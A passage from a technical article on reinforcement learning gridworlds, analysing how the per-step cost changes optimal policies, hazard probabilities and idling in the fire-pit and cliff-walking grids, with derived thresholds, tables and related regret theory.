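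The best move from the starting square changes from up to right at a step cost of 0.7311. Without slips, the top and bottom routes would both take five moves to reach the goal. As before, moving up usually leads to (1,2) and moving right usually leads to (2,1), with the same probabilities, so the agent heads for whichever square is worth more. Square (1,2) is worth $0.973 - 5.28c$ and (2,1) is worth $0.578 - 4.74c$, and these are equal at $c = 0.7311$.

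The bottom route takes fewer expected steps partly because more trips end early in the pit. From (2,1), 21% of trips end in the pit, after 3.77 moves on average. Trips that reach the goal take 5.00 moves on average, compared with 5.26 from (1,2). At a high step cost, the steps avoided by an early fall offset part of the penalty. When the agent switches to the bottom route, its hazard probability from the start rises from 3.6% to 18.9%, and it saves less than half a step on average.

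At a step cost of 1.5643, the agent in (3,1) moves right to (4,1) instead of up towards the goal, and from (4,1) it tries to enter the pit. Its hazard probability from (3,1) rises from 21.1% to 89.2%. Since an agent that starts at (1,1) now heads for (3,1), most of its trips end in the pit too.

The last square to change is (3,2), at a step cost of 1.6497. It changes later than (3,1), even though the pit is one move away and the goal is two, because the agent in (3,2) will very probably reach the goal if it tries. Moving up takes 2.33 expected steps with a 12.3% hazard probability, while moving right into the pit takes 1.38 expected steps with a 90.9% hazard probability. Moving right therefore saves less than one expected step but adds 78.6 percentage points of risk. The agent can also slip down to (3,1) when it moves right, which is a bad place to be when each step costs more than 1.6 points.

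Even when the step cost is above 1.6497, the agent reaches the goal on 11% of trips from the start. Nearly all of these trips begin with a slip from (1,1) up to (1,2). From there, the goal is closer than the pit, so the agent continues along the top route.

### Large changes in risk at particular step costs

The effect of the step cost depends on where the agent starts, so the next table gives the results from both (1,1) and (3,1).

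| Step cost | $h$ from (1,1) | $T$ from (1,1) | $h$ from (3,1) | $T$ from (3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.0274 | 0% | 7.68 | 0% | 10.31 |
| 0.0274 to 0.0448 | 1.4% | 6.68 | 2.6% | 8.42 |
| 0.0448 to 0.0850 | 1.4% | 6.68 | 12.2% | 4.13 |
| 0.0850 to 0.4526 | 2.7% | 6.36 | 13.5% | 3.82 |
| 0.4526 to 0.7311 | 3.6% | 6.33 | 21.1% | 3.49 |
| 0.7311 to 1.5643 | 18.9% | 5.91 | 21.1% | 3.49 |
| 1.5643 to 1.6497 | 79.4% | 5.13 | 89.2% | 2.62 |
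| above 1.6497 | 89.0% | 5.02 | 98.9% | 2.50 |

Most small changes in the step cost don't affect the agent's behavior. A designer could raise the step cost fivefold, from 0.09 to 0.45, without changing the agent's action in any square. But raising it from 0.73 to 0.74 multiplies the hazard probability from the start by about five. The agent behaves identically at 0.75 and 1.56, but at 1.57 its hazard probability is more than four times as high. No step cost produces a hazard probability from the start between 18.9% and 79.4%.

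Each step saved also adds much more risk as the step cost rises. Shortening the run from 7.68 to 6.68 steps adds 1.4 percentage points to the hazard probability, while shortening it from 6.33 to 5.02 adds more than 85. An agent with a very high step cost finishes only about a third sooner than the safest agent, and it almost always ends in a hazard.

A designer who tests only a few step costs can easily miss where the policy changes. Gao (2019), in *CS 486/686 Assignment 4*, asks students to solve the grid at twelve step costs from 0.5 to 1.6, in intervals of 0.1, and at six from 0.03 to 0.08, in intervals of 0.01. According to the calculated switching costs, the optimal policy changes only three times within these two sequences: between 0.04 and 0.05, between 0.7 and 0.8, and between 1.5 and 1.6. The policy is the same for all eight values from 0.8 to 1.5, so a student who tried only those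 might conclude that the step cost has no effect on risk.

Testing from a single starting square can be equally misleading. At a step cost of 0.0448, the hazard probability from (3,1) rises almost fivefold, while the behavior of an agent that starts at (1,1) does not change. In a related example, a policy that Hahsler wrote by hand, the agent goes right in the top row and up everywhere else, including from (4,1) into the pit. At a step cost of 0.04, this policy averaged 0.699 in 1,000 simulated episodes from the usual start, not far below the optimal value of 0.745. From (4,1), it averaged −0.867, while the optimal policy is worth 0.428. The mistake barely affects the score from the usual start because the agent seldom reaches (4,1) from there.

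### Differences between the calculated and printed thresholds

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which contains *Making Complex Decisions*, shows optimal policies for three ranges of positive step cost. It also shows a fourth policy, for a positive living reward, under which the agent avoids both exits. The boundaries of the three ranges compare with the calculation as follows.

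| Printed | Calculated | Change at this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0221 | 0.0221 | (4,1) changes from down to left |
| 0.0850 | 0.0850 | (2,1) changes from left to right |
| 0.4278 | 0.4526 | (4,1) changes from left to up |
| 1.6284 | 1.6497 | (3,2) changes from up to right |

The first two printed values agree with the calculated ones to four decimal places. To check the other two, we can compare the actions at step costs between the printed and calculated values. At $c = 0.44$, moving left from (4,1) is worth −1.446 and moving up −1.484, so the agent should still move left. At $c = 1.64$, moving up from (3,2) is worth −3.066 and moving right −3.075, so the agent should still try for the goal. Both comparisons support the calculated values, although the two actions in the second differ by less than 0.01.

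The different conventions for charging the step cost do not explain the discrepancy, because making the final move free does not change where the ties occur. The textbook leaves the full set of thresholds as an exercise, so its text does not show how Russell and Norvig obtained the two values. They write that there are "six other optimal policies" besides those for the printed ranges. This fits the calculation, which gives nine policies for positive step costs, three of them for the printed ranges. The other six include the policy that the textbook draws separately for a step cost of 0.04.

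The error at 0.4278 has little practical effect, because the printed policy is optimal throughout the printed range and remains optimal beyond it. The error at 1.6284 matters slightly more. Russell and Norvig write that beyond this value the agent heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the pit. The pit is the nearest exit from (3,2), but heading for it is not optimal until the step cost reaches 1.6497.

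Smith's *Expectimax and Utilities*, a later set of slides for a University of Pennsylvania course, gives ranges of $r < -1.65$ and $-0.03 < r < 0$, where $r$ is the reward per action. These limits match the calculated switching costs of 1.6497 and 0.0274 after rounding, while the third edition's 1.6284 and 0.0221 would round to 1.63 and 0.02. Smith's range near zero covers two of the nine policies, but they differ only in the action at (4,1), so an agent that starts at (1,1) behaves the same way under both.

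Gao's lecture notes keep the third edition's thresholds, but one of the policies in the notes does not fit them. The notes draw the grid upside down, with the start in the top left corner. For "painful" step costs above 1.6284, the agent goes right along the start's row to the corner and enters the pit from there. From the square beside the pit, called (3,2) here, it still heads for the goal, which Gao says is "actually better on average". That is true for step costs up to 1.6497, and the complete policy is optimal only between 1.5643 and 1.6497. At a step cost of 2, heading for the goal from (3,2) is worth −3.90 and entering the pit is worth −3.57.

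### The Berkeley version with an adjustable living reward

Students can reproduce these changes with DeNero and Klein's *gridworld.py*, a program from the University of California, Berkeley. It includes Russell and Norvig's layout as "BookGrid" and lets the user set the living reward, the discount and the *noise*, which is the total probability of slipping and defaults to the textbook's value of 0.2. Other teaching material also uses the term "living reward", including the University of Washington's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which adapts slides from the Berkeley course.

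The program's default settings do not reproduce the thresholds above. The living reward starts at zero, but the discount starts at 0.9, so each additional move reduces the value of a later reward by 10%, which makes the agent hurry even without a step cost. The resulting policy is the same as for a step cost between 0.0448 and 0.0850 with no discounting. In (3,1), for example, the agent takes the shortcut past the pit, which is worth 0.475, rather than the long way round, which is worth 0.404. A user who sees a living reward of zero might not expect the agent to take this risk.

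To find the step costs at which the best policy changes, the user has to set the discount to 1 and vary the living reward. The user also has to run many more rounds of value iteration than the default ten. Ten rounds account for only ten actions, which is too few to evaluate a policy that takes ten moves on average just to leave (4,1).

Without slips, the agent enters the pit only if doing so saves enough moves to make up for the two-point difference between the exits. From (4,1), the pit is one move away and the goal is four, so the agent enters the pit when the step cost is above $2/3$. From (3,2), choosing the pit saves only one move, so the step cost must be above 2. With the usual slips, these thresholds fall to 0.4526 and 1.6497, because the trip to the goal takes longer and may end in the pit anyway.

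## When does an agent walk off the cliff on purpose?

An agent walks off a cliff on purpose when the fall ends the episode and costs less than the rest of the walk to the goal. In the fire-pit grid, the agent starts to aim for the pit from one square when the step cost exceeds 0.4526. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking grid, jumping is never the best plan, whatever the step cost, because the episode continues after a fall. If the cliff ends the episode, jumping becomes the best plan from the start square once the step cost exceeds about 7.7.

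### A fall that returns the agent to the start

The cliff-walking grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the cliff fills the ten squares between them. Every move costs 1, except a move into the cliff, which costs 100 and puts the agent back at the start. The shortest safe path goes up one square, right eleven and down one. It takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. The path runs along the edge of the cliff, but the agent is in no danger there because moves always work as intended.

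Readers often miss that the episode continues after the agent falls off the cliff and returns to the start. The *Cliff Walking* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, states that the player keeps moving until it reaches the goal. *NS-Gym* (2025), a simulation framework for environments that change over time, describes the agent as returning to the start "without ending the episode".

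A jump from the start therefore loses 100 points and leaves the agent where it was. Jumping from anywhere else is worse. From the square above the last piece of cliff, the goal is 2 moves away, but after a fall it is 13 moves away. The jump loses $100 + 11c$ points, which is 111 at a step cost of 1 and 210 at a step cost of 10. The loss grows with the step cost because the agent has to repeat steps.

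A time limit creates an exception. In *QnRL* (2026), which tests quantum reinforcement learning on the same grid, an episode also ends after $N$ steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. An agent could then jump off the cliff at every step, for a total penalty of $100N$, instead of walking to the goal for $13c$. With a limit of 100 steps, jumping is better only when the step cost $c$ is above 769.

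### A cliff that ends the episode

Now let the cliff end the episode, with the 100-point penalty still replacing the step cost of the fatal move. From the start, jumping is worth −100 and walking to the goal is worth $-13c$. Jumping is better when

$$c > \frac{100}{13} \approx 7.69.$$

At the textbook's step cost of 1, walking is better by 87 points. At a step cost of 8, it is worse by 4.

The threshold depends on where the agent is:

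| Position | Moves to the goal | Jumping is best when $c$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 | 7.69 |
| Above the first cliff square | 11 | 9.09 |
| Above the sixth cliff square | 6 | 16.67 |
| Above the tenth cliff square | 2 | 50 |

The start has the lowest threshold because it has the longest walk to the goal of any square next to the cliff. At a step cost of 8, an agent jumps from the start but walks to the goal from any other square.

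There is a general rule for moves that always work. Suppose the goal is $d_G$ moves away and the nearest hazard is $d_H$ moves away, and every move costs $c$. Walking to the goal is worth $G - cd_G$ and jumping is worth $-H - cd_H$, so the agent should jump when

$$c > \frac{G+H}{d_G - d_H}.$$

The denominator is how much farther away the goal is than the cliff. If the goal is at least as close as the cliff, jumping is never the better choice. The same rule gives the thresholds of $2/3$ and 2 in the fire-pit grid without slips.

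In the cliff grid, walking from the start to the goal takes 12 more moves than jumping off the cliff, so the rule gives a threshold of $100/12 \approx 8.33$ if the fatal move also costs $c$. The grid's threshold is lower, at $100/13 \approx 7.69$, because the fatal move has no step cost and jumping therefore saves the agent all 13 step costs of walking.

Several researchers have used terminal cliffs with step costs far too low to make jumping the better choice. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives 100 points for the goal, −100 for the cliff and −1 for every other move. On a grid of the textbook's size, jumping from the start would be better than walking to the goal if the step cost were above 16.7. *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps the same cliff penalty and step cost but gives only 10 points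 for the goal, which would lower the threshold to 9.2.

*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shrinks the grid to five by five, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling off the cliff and a step cost of 0.02. If the start and goal are in opposite bottom corners, as in the original, reaching the goal takes five more moves than stepping off the cliff. The threshold step cost is then $2/5 = 0.4$, which is 20 times the paper's step cost.

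These margins shrink as the grid gets wider. If we stretch the textbook's grid to 100 columns and make the cliff terminal, the walk takes 101 steps, and jumping becomes the best plan even at the ordinary step cost of 1. So a designer who copies the rewards from a small grid into a large one can make jumping optimal without changing the step cost.

All these thresholds apply to an agent that knows where the goal is. A learning agent that has not found the goal yet may jump at a much lower step cost.

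### Ending the episode to avoid the step cost

The agent gains by jumping because the step cost applies only while the episode continues. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a task called EarlyTerm- that has no goal reward or hazard penalty. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is −1, so the best plan is to end the episode immediately. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the best plan is to stay.

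The tasks expose a common mistake in imitation learning, where an agent infers rewards from demonstrations. Many implementations assign every terminal state a value of zero, regardless of the rewards inferred elsewhere. If those rewards are negative, the agent has a reason to end the episode early, even though nobody chose a step cost.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a related result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. In the paper's model, death has an implicit value of zero, which stays fixed when all the other rewards shift. An agent that avoids death when rewards are positive will seek it when they are negative, if some action leads to certain death. The paper proposes using this effect as a tripwire that would make a dangerously intelligent agent shut itself down.

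A step cost shifts rewards in the same way, since it lowers the reward for every move but leaves the reward after death at zero. The hazard penalty $H$ raises the step cost at which the agent starts walking off the cliff on purpose, because dying must save it more than $H$ in expected step costs.

### A corridor with three best plans

In the cliff grid with certain moves, the agent either walks along the edge or jumps. If the edge is slippery, a safe detour can also be the best plan. Consider a corridor beside a terminal cliff, with no goal reward and a hazard penalty of 100. Every move costs $c$, including a fatal one. The agent has three options:

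- A detour that reaches the goal in 12 steps without danger.
- An edge route of 10 steps, with a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each step.
- A jump off the cliff, which is one step away.

The agent survives all ten steps of the edge route with probability $0.99^{10} = 0.9044$, so its hazard probability is 9.56%. Its expected number of steps is

$$T = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^9 = 9.56.$$

The agent takes 9.56 steps on average, rather than 10, because some trips end early in a fall. Each step carries a 1% chance of losing 100 points, an average loss of 1 point, so the expected loss from falling is also 9.56 points.

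| Plan | $h$ | $T$ | Return | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0% | 12 | $-12c$ | $c \le 3.92$ |
| Edge | 9.56% | 9.56 | $-9.56 - 9.56c$ | $3.92 \le c \le 10.56$ |
| Jump | 100% | 1 | $-100 - c$ | $c \ge 10.56$ |

The two switching costs are

$$\frac{9.56}{12 - 9.56} \approx 3.92 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100 - 9.56}{9.56 - 1} \approx 10.56.$$

At a step cost of 1, the detour is better than the edge route, at −12 against −19.1. At 5, the edge route is slightly better, at −57.4 against −60. At 12, the jump is best, at −112 against −124.3 for the edge route and −144 for the detour. The detour and the jump tie at a step cost of 9.09, but the agent takes neither because the edge route is better than both at that cost.

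If the chance of slipping is only 0.1% per step, the edge route's hazard probability falls to 0.996% and its expected number of steps rises to 9.96. The agent then prefers the edge to the detour at any step cost above about 0.49, an eighth of the previous threshold. The safer edge raises the threshold for jumping only slightly, from 10.56 to 11.06, because that threshold depends mainly on the length of the walk.

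Making the edge safer can therefore lead to more falls. At a step cost of 1, an agent with a 1% chance of slipping takes the detour and never falls. When the chance of slipping drops to 0.1%, the same agent walks along the edge and falls on about one trip in a hundred. Its expected return still rises, from −12 to about −10.95.

If the chance of slipping is above about 3.8% per step, no step cost makes the edge route optimal. At 4%, for example, the agent takes the risk-free detour until the step cost reaches 9.09, and above that it jumps off the cliff to certain death.

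Suppose instead that a fall returns the agent to the start of the corridor, as in the textbook's grid. With a 1% chance of slipping, the edge route now takes 10.57 steps on average, because the agent sometimes has to begin again, and it costs another 10.57 points in falls. The agent prefers the edge to the detour when the step cost is above

$$\frac{10.57}{12 - 10.57} \approx 7.41,$$

compared with 3.92 when the cliff is terminal, and it never jumps. If the chance of slipping is above about 3.2%, the repeated steps make the edge route slower than the detour on average. Raising the step cost then gives the agent no reason to use the edge.

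### The slippery cliff in Gymnasium

Gymnasium's cliff grid still uses the textbook's rewards of −1 and −100 as of version 1.3.0 (April 2026), the latest release listed in Gymnasium's *Release Notes*. According to those notes, version 1.0.0 (October 2024) added an option for slippery moves, which is off by default. The documentation describes no setting for the step cost, so anyone who wants to vary it has to change the rewards in code.

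The slippery option makes moves far less reliable than in the corridor. The *Toy Text* documentation for EnvPool, another library that includes the grid, states that the agent is equally likely to move in the intended direction or in either of the two perpendicular directions. An agent that tries to move right along the edge therefore has a one-in-three chance of falling on each move.

The agent can still reach the goal without falling. In the row above the cliff, it can always move up safely, since an upward move can slip only left or right. At the start, moving up has a one-in-three chance of slipping right into the cliff. Moving left into the outer wall is safer because it has a one-in-three chance of taking the agent up and otherwise leaves it in place. The most cautious agent in the fire-pit grid bumps into walls for the same reason.

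A fall does not end the episode, so the agent can fall several times. The expected number of falls therefore replaces the hazard probability in the return. The exchange argument still applies, so raising the step cost never reduces the expected number of falls under the optimal policy.

StFX's *Cliff Walking*, a university assignment based on Gymnasium's code, has students calculate one policy for reliable moves and another for slippery moves, then explain the difference. Like Hahsler's code, it gives the final move to the goal a reward of 0, so the shortest path returns −12 instead of −13.

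### Edge-walking with a fixed step cost

Sutton and Barto use the cliff grid to compare two learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA. The step cost is always 1, so it doesn't explain why the two agents take different routes. Both agents choose a random action 10% of the time to explore. One of the four actions leads off the cliff, so an agent walking along the edge steps off by accident on 2.5% of its moves, or on roughly 22% of trips past all ten cliff squares.

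Q-learning estimates the value of each action as if the agent will make the best choice from then on. It therefore learns the 13-step path along the edge, which is optimal once the agent has stopped exploring, but the agent sometimes falls while it is still exploring. SARSA estimates values using the actions the agent actually takes, including the random ones. As artint.info's *13.7 On-Policy Learning* explains, these values depend on how the agent explores. The SARSA agent learns a longer path away from the cliff and scores better during training. If both agents gradually stop exploring, both learn the optimal path.

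For the SARSA agent, exploration has the same effect as a slippery floor. *Cliff Walking Problem* (Farsang, 2020) calculates the value of each square in the extreme case, where the agent always moves at random. Moving towards the highest-valued squares then leads up to the top row, across and down again if the cliff penalty is large, but along the edge if it is zero.

The discount factor can also change the route. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), falling off a cliff ends the episode and loses 10 points, while reaching the goal earns 20. The step cost is 2 near the cliff and 1 elsewhere, and one move in ten goes in a random other direction. The agent goes near the edge only when the discount factor is large. At a discount factor of 0.5, for example, a 20-point goal ten moves away is worth only 0.02, while a fall on the next move still subtracts 5,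 so the agent has little reason to risk a fall.

In the Berkeley gridworld program, by contrast, the agent took the shortcut past the fire pit with a discount factor of 0.9, but would have avoided that shortcut without discounting. Stronger discounting can therefore make an agent more careful in one grid and less careful in another.

Students can explore these effects in an exercise that uses the Berkeley program. Swarthmore's *Lab 5* describes a grid with a nearby exit worth 1 point, a distant exit worth 10 and a row of terminal cliff squares along the bottom. In the version in Stony Brook's *Project 5* (2025), the agent loses 10 points for falling off the cliff, and students choose the discount, noise and living reward to produce five kinds of behaviour. Four combine a preference for one exit with either risking or avoiding the cliff, and the fifth avoids both exits and the cliff, so that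 the episode never ends. Jumping off the cliff on purpose is not one of the five, although a large enough step cost would produce it wherever the cliff is closer than both exits.

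## How small can the step cost be before the agent stands still?

Without a time limit or discounting, any step cost above zero keeps the agent from standing still forever, because the total cost of waiting would be infinite. A time limit or discount factor makes that total finite. The agent may then prefer to wait if every way out has a poor expected outcome and the step cost is below a threshold, which depends on the time limit or discount factor. The grids have no action for staying put, so a waiting agent bumps into walls or moves back and forth between squares.

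### When every step pays

With a positive living reward, the agent gains by never finishing. *Making Complex Decisions* shows that, in the fire-pit grid, the agent then needs a particular action in only three squares: down in (4,1), left in (3,2) and left in (3,3). It can do anything in the other squares, because no single move from them can reach an exit. Every policy that includes those three actions earns an infinite total reward.

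The actions in (4,1) and (3,2) are the same as in the optimal policy for step costs below 0.0221. The two policies have to differ only in (3,3), the square beside the goal. With a tiny positive step cost, the agent there moves right and finishes, whereas with a tiny negative step cost, which is a reward for each step, it moves left and never finishes.

The size of the living reward matters only if something limits the total the agent can collect. With no limit, an agent that earns 0.001 per step collects more than the goal's 1 point by staying for over 1,000 steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a living reward of $r$ per step is worth at most $r/(1-\gamma)$ in total. At $r = 0.04$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever is worth 0.4, so the agent heads for the goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is worth 4, so the agent avoids both exits. With a time limit, the agent collects the living reward until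 the deadline is near, then goes to the goal with a few moves to spare in case it slips.

### When steps are free

When the step cost is zero, idling is worth 0 and a proper policy with hazard probability $h$ is worth $G - (G+H)h$. Idling is therefore better if every proper policy has a hazard probability above $G/(G+H)$. This threshold is 50% when $G = H = 1$ and about 9% when $G = 1$ and $H = 10$.

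The fire-pit grid has a safe route from every square, so leaving is worth 1 and idling forever is never optimal. But the agent can keep putting off leaving, as in the earlier example with rooms A and B. Every non-terminal square has a value of 1, so moving left from (3,3) appears as good as moving right, and an agent that always breaks this tie in favour of left never reaches the goal.

This explains why Russell and Norvig give the no-risk policy for living rewards strictly between −0.0221 and 0, while Gao includes 0. The policy is optimal at 0, but so are many slower ones. Bertsekas and Yu warn that value iteration may not converge to the optimal costs in more general problems that allow round trips with zero total cost.

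### The forced gamble

Once the step cost is positive, an agent with unlimited time must eventually leave, even if leaving is a bad bet. Suppose $G = 1$, $H = 10$, and the only way out takes 5 expected steps and has a 50% hazard probability. Its return is

$$0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 10 - 5c = -4.5 - 5c.$$

At $c = 0$, the agent does better by idling, for a return of 0. At $c = 0.000001$, it takes the gamble, because idling would lose more than 4.5 points after about 4.5 million steps and keep losing. The best achievable return drops from 0 to about −4.5 as soon as $c$ rises above zero.

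Raising the hazard penalty does not stop the agent from taking the gamble. With $H = 1{,}000{,}000$, the gamble loses almost 500,000 points on average, and the agent still takes it at any positive step cost. The ratio $c/(G+H)$ only determines which of several ways out the agent prefers.

A designer who adds a tiny step cost just to break ties therefore also rules out waiting as a response to danger. This is harmless in the fire-pit grid, where a safe route always exists, but it matters in problems where the agent should sometimes refuse to act.

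### Time limits

If the episode stops after $N$ steps, idling costs only $cN$. The agent takes the gamble when its return is above $-cN$, which means that

$$c > \frac{Hh - G(1-h)}{N - T}.$$

The numerator is the expected loss from the gamble before step costs, and the denominator is the number of steps it saves. The formula assumes that the gamble always finishes within the limit. In the example, the expected loss is 4.5 points.

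| Time limit $N$ | The agent gambles when $c$ is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 |
| none | 0 |

Changing the time limit can therefore change how much risk the agent takes. At a step cost of 0.01 and a limit of 100 steps, idling costs 1 point and gambling costs 4.55, so the agent idles. If the designer raises the limit to 1,000 steps, idling costs 10 points, so the agent gambles.

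The choice also depends on how much time is left, as it does at (3,1) in the fire-pit grid. At $c = 0.1$, the agent gambles if it has more than 50 steps left and otherwise waits for the episode to end.

If the way out has a positive expected value, the threshold is negative and the agent leaves even when $c = 0$, so a very small step cost is enough. Raising $c$ never makes idling more attractive than a way out that fits within the time limit. Preventing idleness therefore sets only a lower limit on the step cost, and the upper limit comes from the need to prevent recklessness.

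### Discounting

With discounting, an agent that idles forever incurs a total cost of $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $100c$, the same as under a time limit of 100 steps.

To find the threshold, suppose the gamble takes exactly five moves and its outcome follows the fifth. It is better than idling when

$$-4.5\,\gamma^5 - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^5}{1-\gamma} \;>\; -\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

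The terms simplify to $c > 4.5\,(1-\gamma)$. The route length cancels out because the discount shrinks both the loss at the end and the waiting costs the agent avoids from then on. The threshold is 0.45 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.045 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.0045 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

Discounting can also keep the agent still when leaving is risk-free but has a high cost. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon et al., 2019) describes an agent that can stay at a small cost per step or leave at a larger one-off cost. If staying costs 0.04 per step and leaving costs 1, the agent should leave when there is no discounting. At $\gamma = 0.95$, staying forever has a total discounted cost of only 0.8, so the agent stays.

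Judging the agent by its average cost per step has a similar effect. In the same example, an agent that leaves and returns to the start loses 1 point every two steps, or 0.5 per step, while an agent that stays and never finishes loses only 0.04 per step.

### Why a tiny step cost can fail in practice

The results for unlimited time assume that the agent's values are exact. In practice, a program has to calculate or estimate them, and a small step cost produces small differences between good and bad actions.

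In the fire-pit grid, when the step cost $c$ is below 0.0221, moving left instead of right from (3,3) adds 2.9 expected steps and no danger. The values of the two moves differ by $2.9c$, which is 0.029 at $c = 0.01$ and 0.00029 at $c = 0.0001$. At the smaller step cost, an estimation error of 0.001 can make the agent choose left, and if the error persists, the agent keeps turning away from the goal.

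An agent that learns from experience also has to distinguish the effect of the step cost from random variation in its outcomes. Suppose it is still exploring and ends in the pit on 1% of trips. The final reward of +1 or −1 then has a standard deviation of about 0.2. The agent needs about 25 trips at $c = 0.04$, and about 40,000 at $c = 0.001$, to estimate the average final reward with a standard error no larger than one step cost.

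An agent can choose the best actions even when its values are inaccurate. In an example from *Making Complex Decisions* with $\gamma = 0.9$, value iteration finds the optimal policy for the fire-pit grid after four rounds, when the largest error in the values is still 0.46. Errors matter only if they change the ranking of the actions. Discounting helps in that example because it makes the agent hurry whatever the step cost.

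A small step cost can also slow planning. When value iteration starts from zero, its values after $n$ rounds are those of the problem with a time limit of $n$ steps. In the gamble example, waiting therefore looks better until $n$ exceeds $4.5/c + 5$, which takes 118 rounds at $c = 0.04$ and more than 45,000 at $c = 0.0001$. Many programs stop when no value changes by more than some tolerance in a round. If the agent can't turn back once it sets off, only the value of waiting still changes after the first few rounds, falling by $c$ each time. With a tolerance of 0.001 and a step cost of 0.0001, the program stops too early and returns a policy of waiting forever.

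*On the Speed of Convergence of Value Iteration on Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems* proves a general bound on the convergence time that depends on the largest optimal cost divided by the smallest cost of a move. In the gamble example, this ratio grows roughly as $1/c$.

Discounting speeds up planning but also lowers the total step cost of idling. According to the formula in Russell and Norvig's chapter, reducing the error to a thousandth of the largest reward takes at most 94 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$, about 1,200 at 0.99 and about 14,500 at 0.999. For the same values of $\gamma$, idling costs at most $10c$, $100c$ and $1{,}000c$ in total.

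### The smallest cost in learning theory

When an agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, researchers often assume that every move costs at least $c_{\min} > 0$. They usually measure performance by *regret*, the total cost the agent accumulates over $K$ episodes minus the expected total for the best proper policy. They prove upper bounds on regret that hold with high probability.

UC-SSP, the algorithm in *No-Regret Exploration*, starts each episode with a policy estimated to reach the goal at low cost. If the agent hasn't arrived by a cutoff, UC-SSP switches to policies chosen only to reach the goal quickly, whatever the cost. The proven upper bound on the cutoff is proportional to $c_{\max}/c_{\min}$, the largest cost divided by the smallest, so a bad policy may run for longer when the smallest cost is tiny. The main term of the regret bound grows with the square root of this ratio,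 so making the smallest cost 100 times smaller multiplies that term by ten.

When some moves are free, Tarbouriech and colleagues add a small cost to every move in the model UC-SSP plans with, and reduce this added cost from episode to episode. The regret bound over $K$ episodes then grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$. After a million episodes, $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000.

The added cost is a step cost, so it can change which policy is best. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* raises every cost to at least $\epsilon$, which adds at most $\epsilon T_\star K$ to the regret over $K$ episodes, where $T_\star$ is the longest expected time the best proper policy needs from any state. With $\epsilon = S^2A/K$, for $S$ states and $A$ actions, one of its results recovers a regret bound that grows as $\sqrt{K}$.

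We apply this choice to the fire-pit grid with free moves, treating the pit as a tenth state whose only exit costs $G+H = 2$. The theory requires costs between 0 and 1, so we divide all costs by 2. For 10,000 episodes, $\epsilon$ is $400/10{,}000 = 0.04$, or 0.08 points per step in the grid's original units. At that step cost, the best policy takes the shortcut from (3,1), with a hazard probability of 12.2%. For a million episodes, the added cost falls to 0.0008 points per step, and the best policy takes no risk.

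Later algorithms depend much less on the smallest cost. In *Stochastic Shortest Path*, Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues (2021) prove a bound for their algorithm EB-SSP in which $c_{\min}$ appears only inside logarithms. Making $c_{\min}$ 100 times smaller adds 4.6 to each logarithm. EB-SSP's model of the environment includes a small extra chance of reaching the goal after every move. This extra chance shrinks as the agent gains experience. Every policy is therefore proper in the model, even if the agent's data contain no route to the goal.

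With free moves, EB-SSP can use an added cost of about $1/(T_\star K)$, which increases the total cost by only about 1 point over all $K$ episodes. The designer needs a rough estimate of $T_\star$ to set this added cost. *OPSRL-SSP* (Xu, Wei and Chen, 2026) achieves a similar bound for positive costs by sampling possible transition probabilities. For free moves, it also raises every cost to at least $\epsilon$, and its bound includes the same extra term, $K\epsilon T_\star$.

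An agent can have low regret without being able to identify a good policy and commit to it. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, study this harder task for a learner that can sample any action in any state. They prove that the number of samples needed in the worst case is inversely proportional to $c_{\min}$. If $c_{\min}$ is zero, some problems cannot be solved with any finite number of samples.

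Their example has a room where staying is free and leaving costs 0.5. If a learner stays $n$ times and nothing happens, staying might still have a one-in-$n$ chance per step of leading to the goal for free, in which case the learner should stay, or of leading to a state where the only exit costs 1, in which case it should leave. When $n$ is large, a one-in-$n$ event fails to occur in $n$ tries about 37% of the time, so the learner can't reliably tell these cases apart.

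With a positive step cost, the learner doesn't have to look for very rare events. If staying costs $c$ per step, waiting for a one-in-$n$ event costs $cn$ on average. Once this exceeds 0.5, leaving is better even if the event leads to the goal for free. At $c = 0.01$, the learner can ignore any event with a chance below one in 50.

The usual definition of regret also requires the agent to gamble, because regret is infinite if an episode never ends. An agent that refuses a 50% chance of disaster therefore gets the worst possible score. To make efficient learning possible, Chen and colleagues also study problems in which the agent can go directly to the goal from any state at a fixed cost. A similar exit would remove the need to gamble. If the agent in the earlier example could end the episode in one move for 2 points, it would do so at any positive step cost.

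## Is there a step cost that avoids both idleness and recklessness?

In a single known problem with unlimited time and no discounting, a small enough step cost avoids both idleness and recklessness. It makes the agent finish with the lowest hazard probability that any proper policy can achieve. With a time limit, there may be no suitable step cost, and no single value works in all problems.

### One known problem with unlimited time

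Suppose a problem has finitely many states and actions and at least one proper policy. Any positive step cost rules out idling, so the agent chooses only among the proper policies. Let $h_0$ be the lowest hazard probability of any deterministic proper policy, and let $T_0$ be the fewest expected steps among the policies that achieve it. A policy with both values is the *cautious policy*.

Another policy $\pi$ can beat the cautious policy only by being faster, and every faster policy is also more dangerous. By the switching-cost formula, it takes the lead when the step cost exceeds

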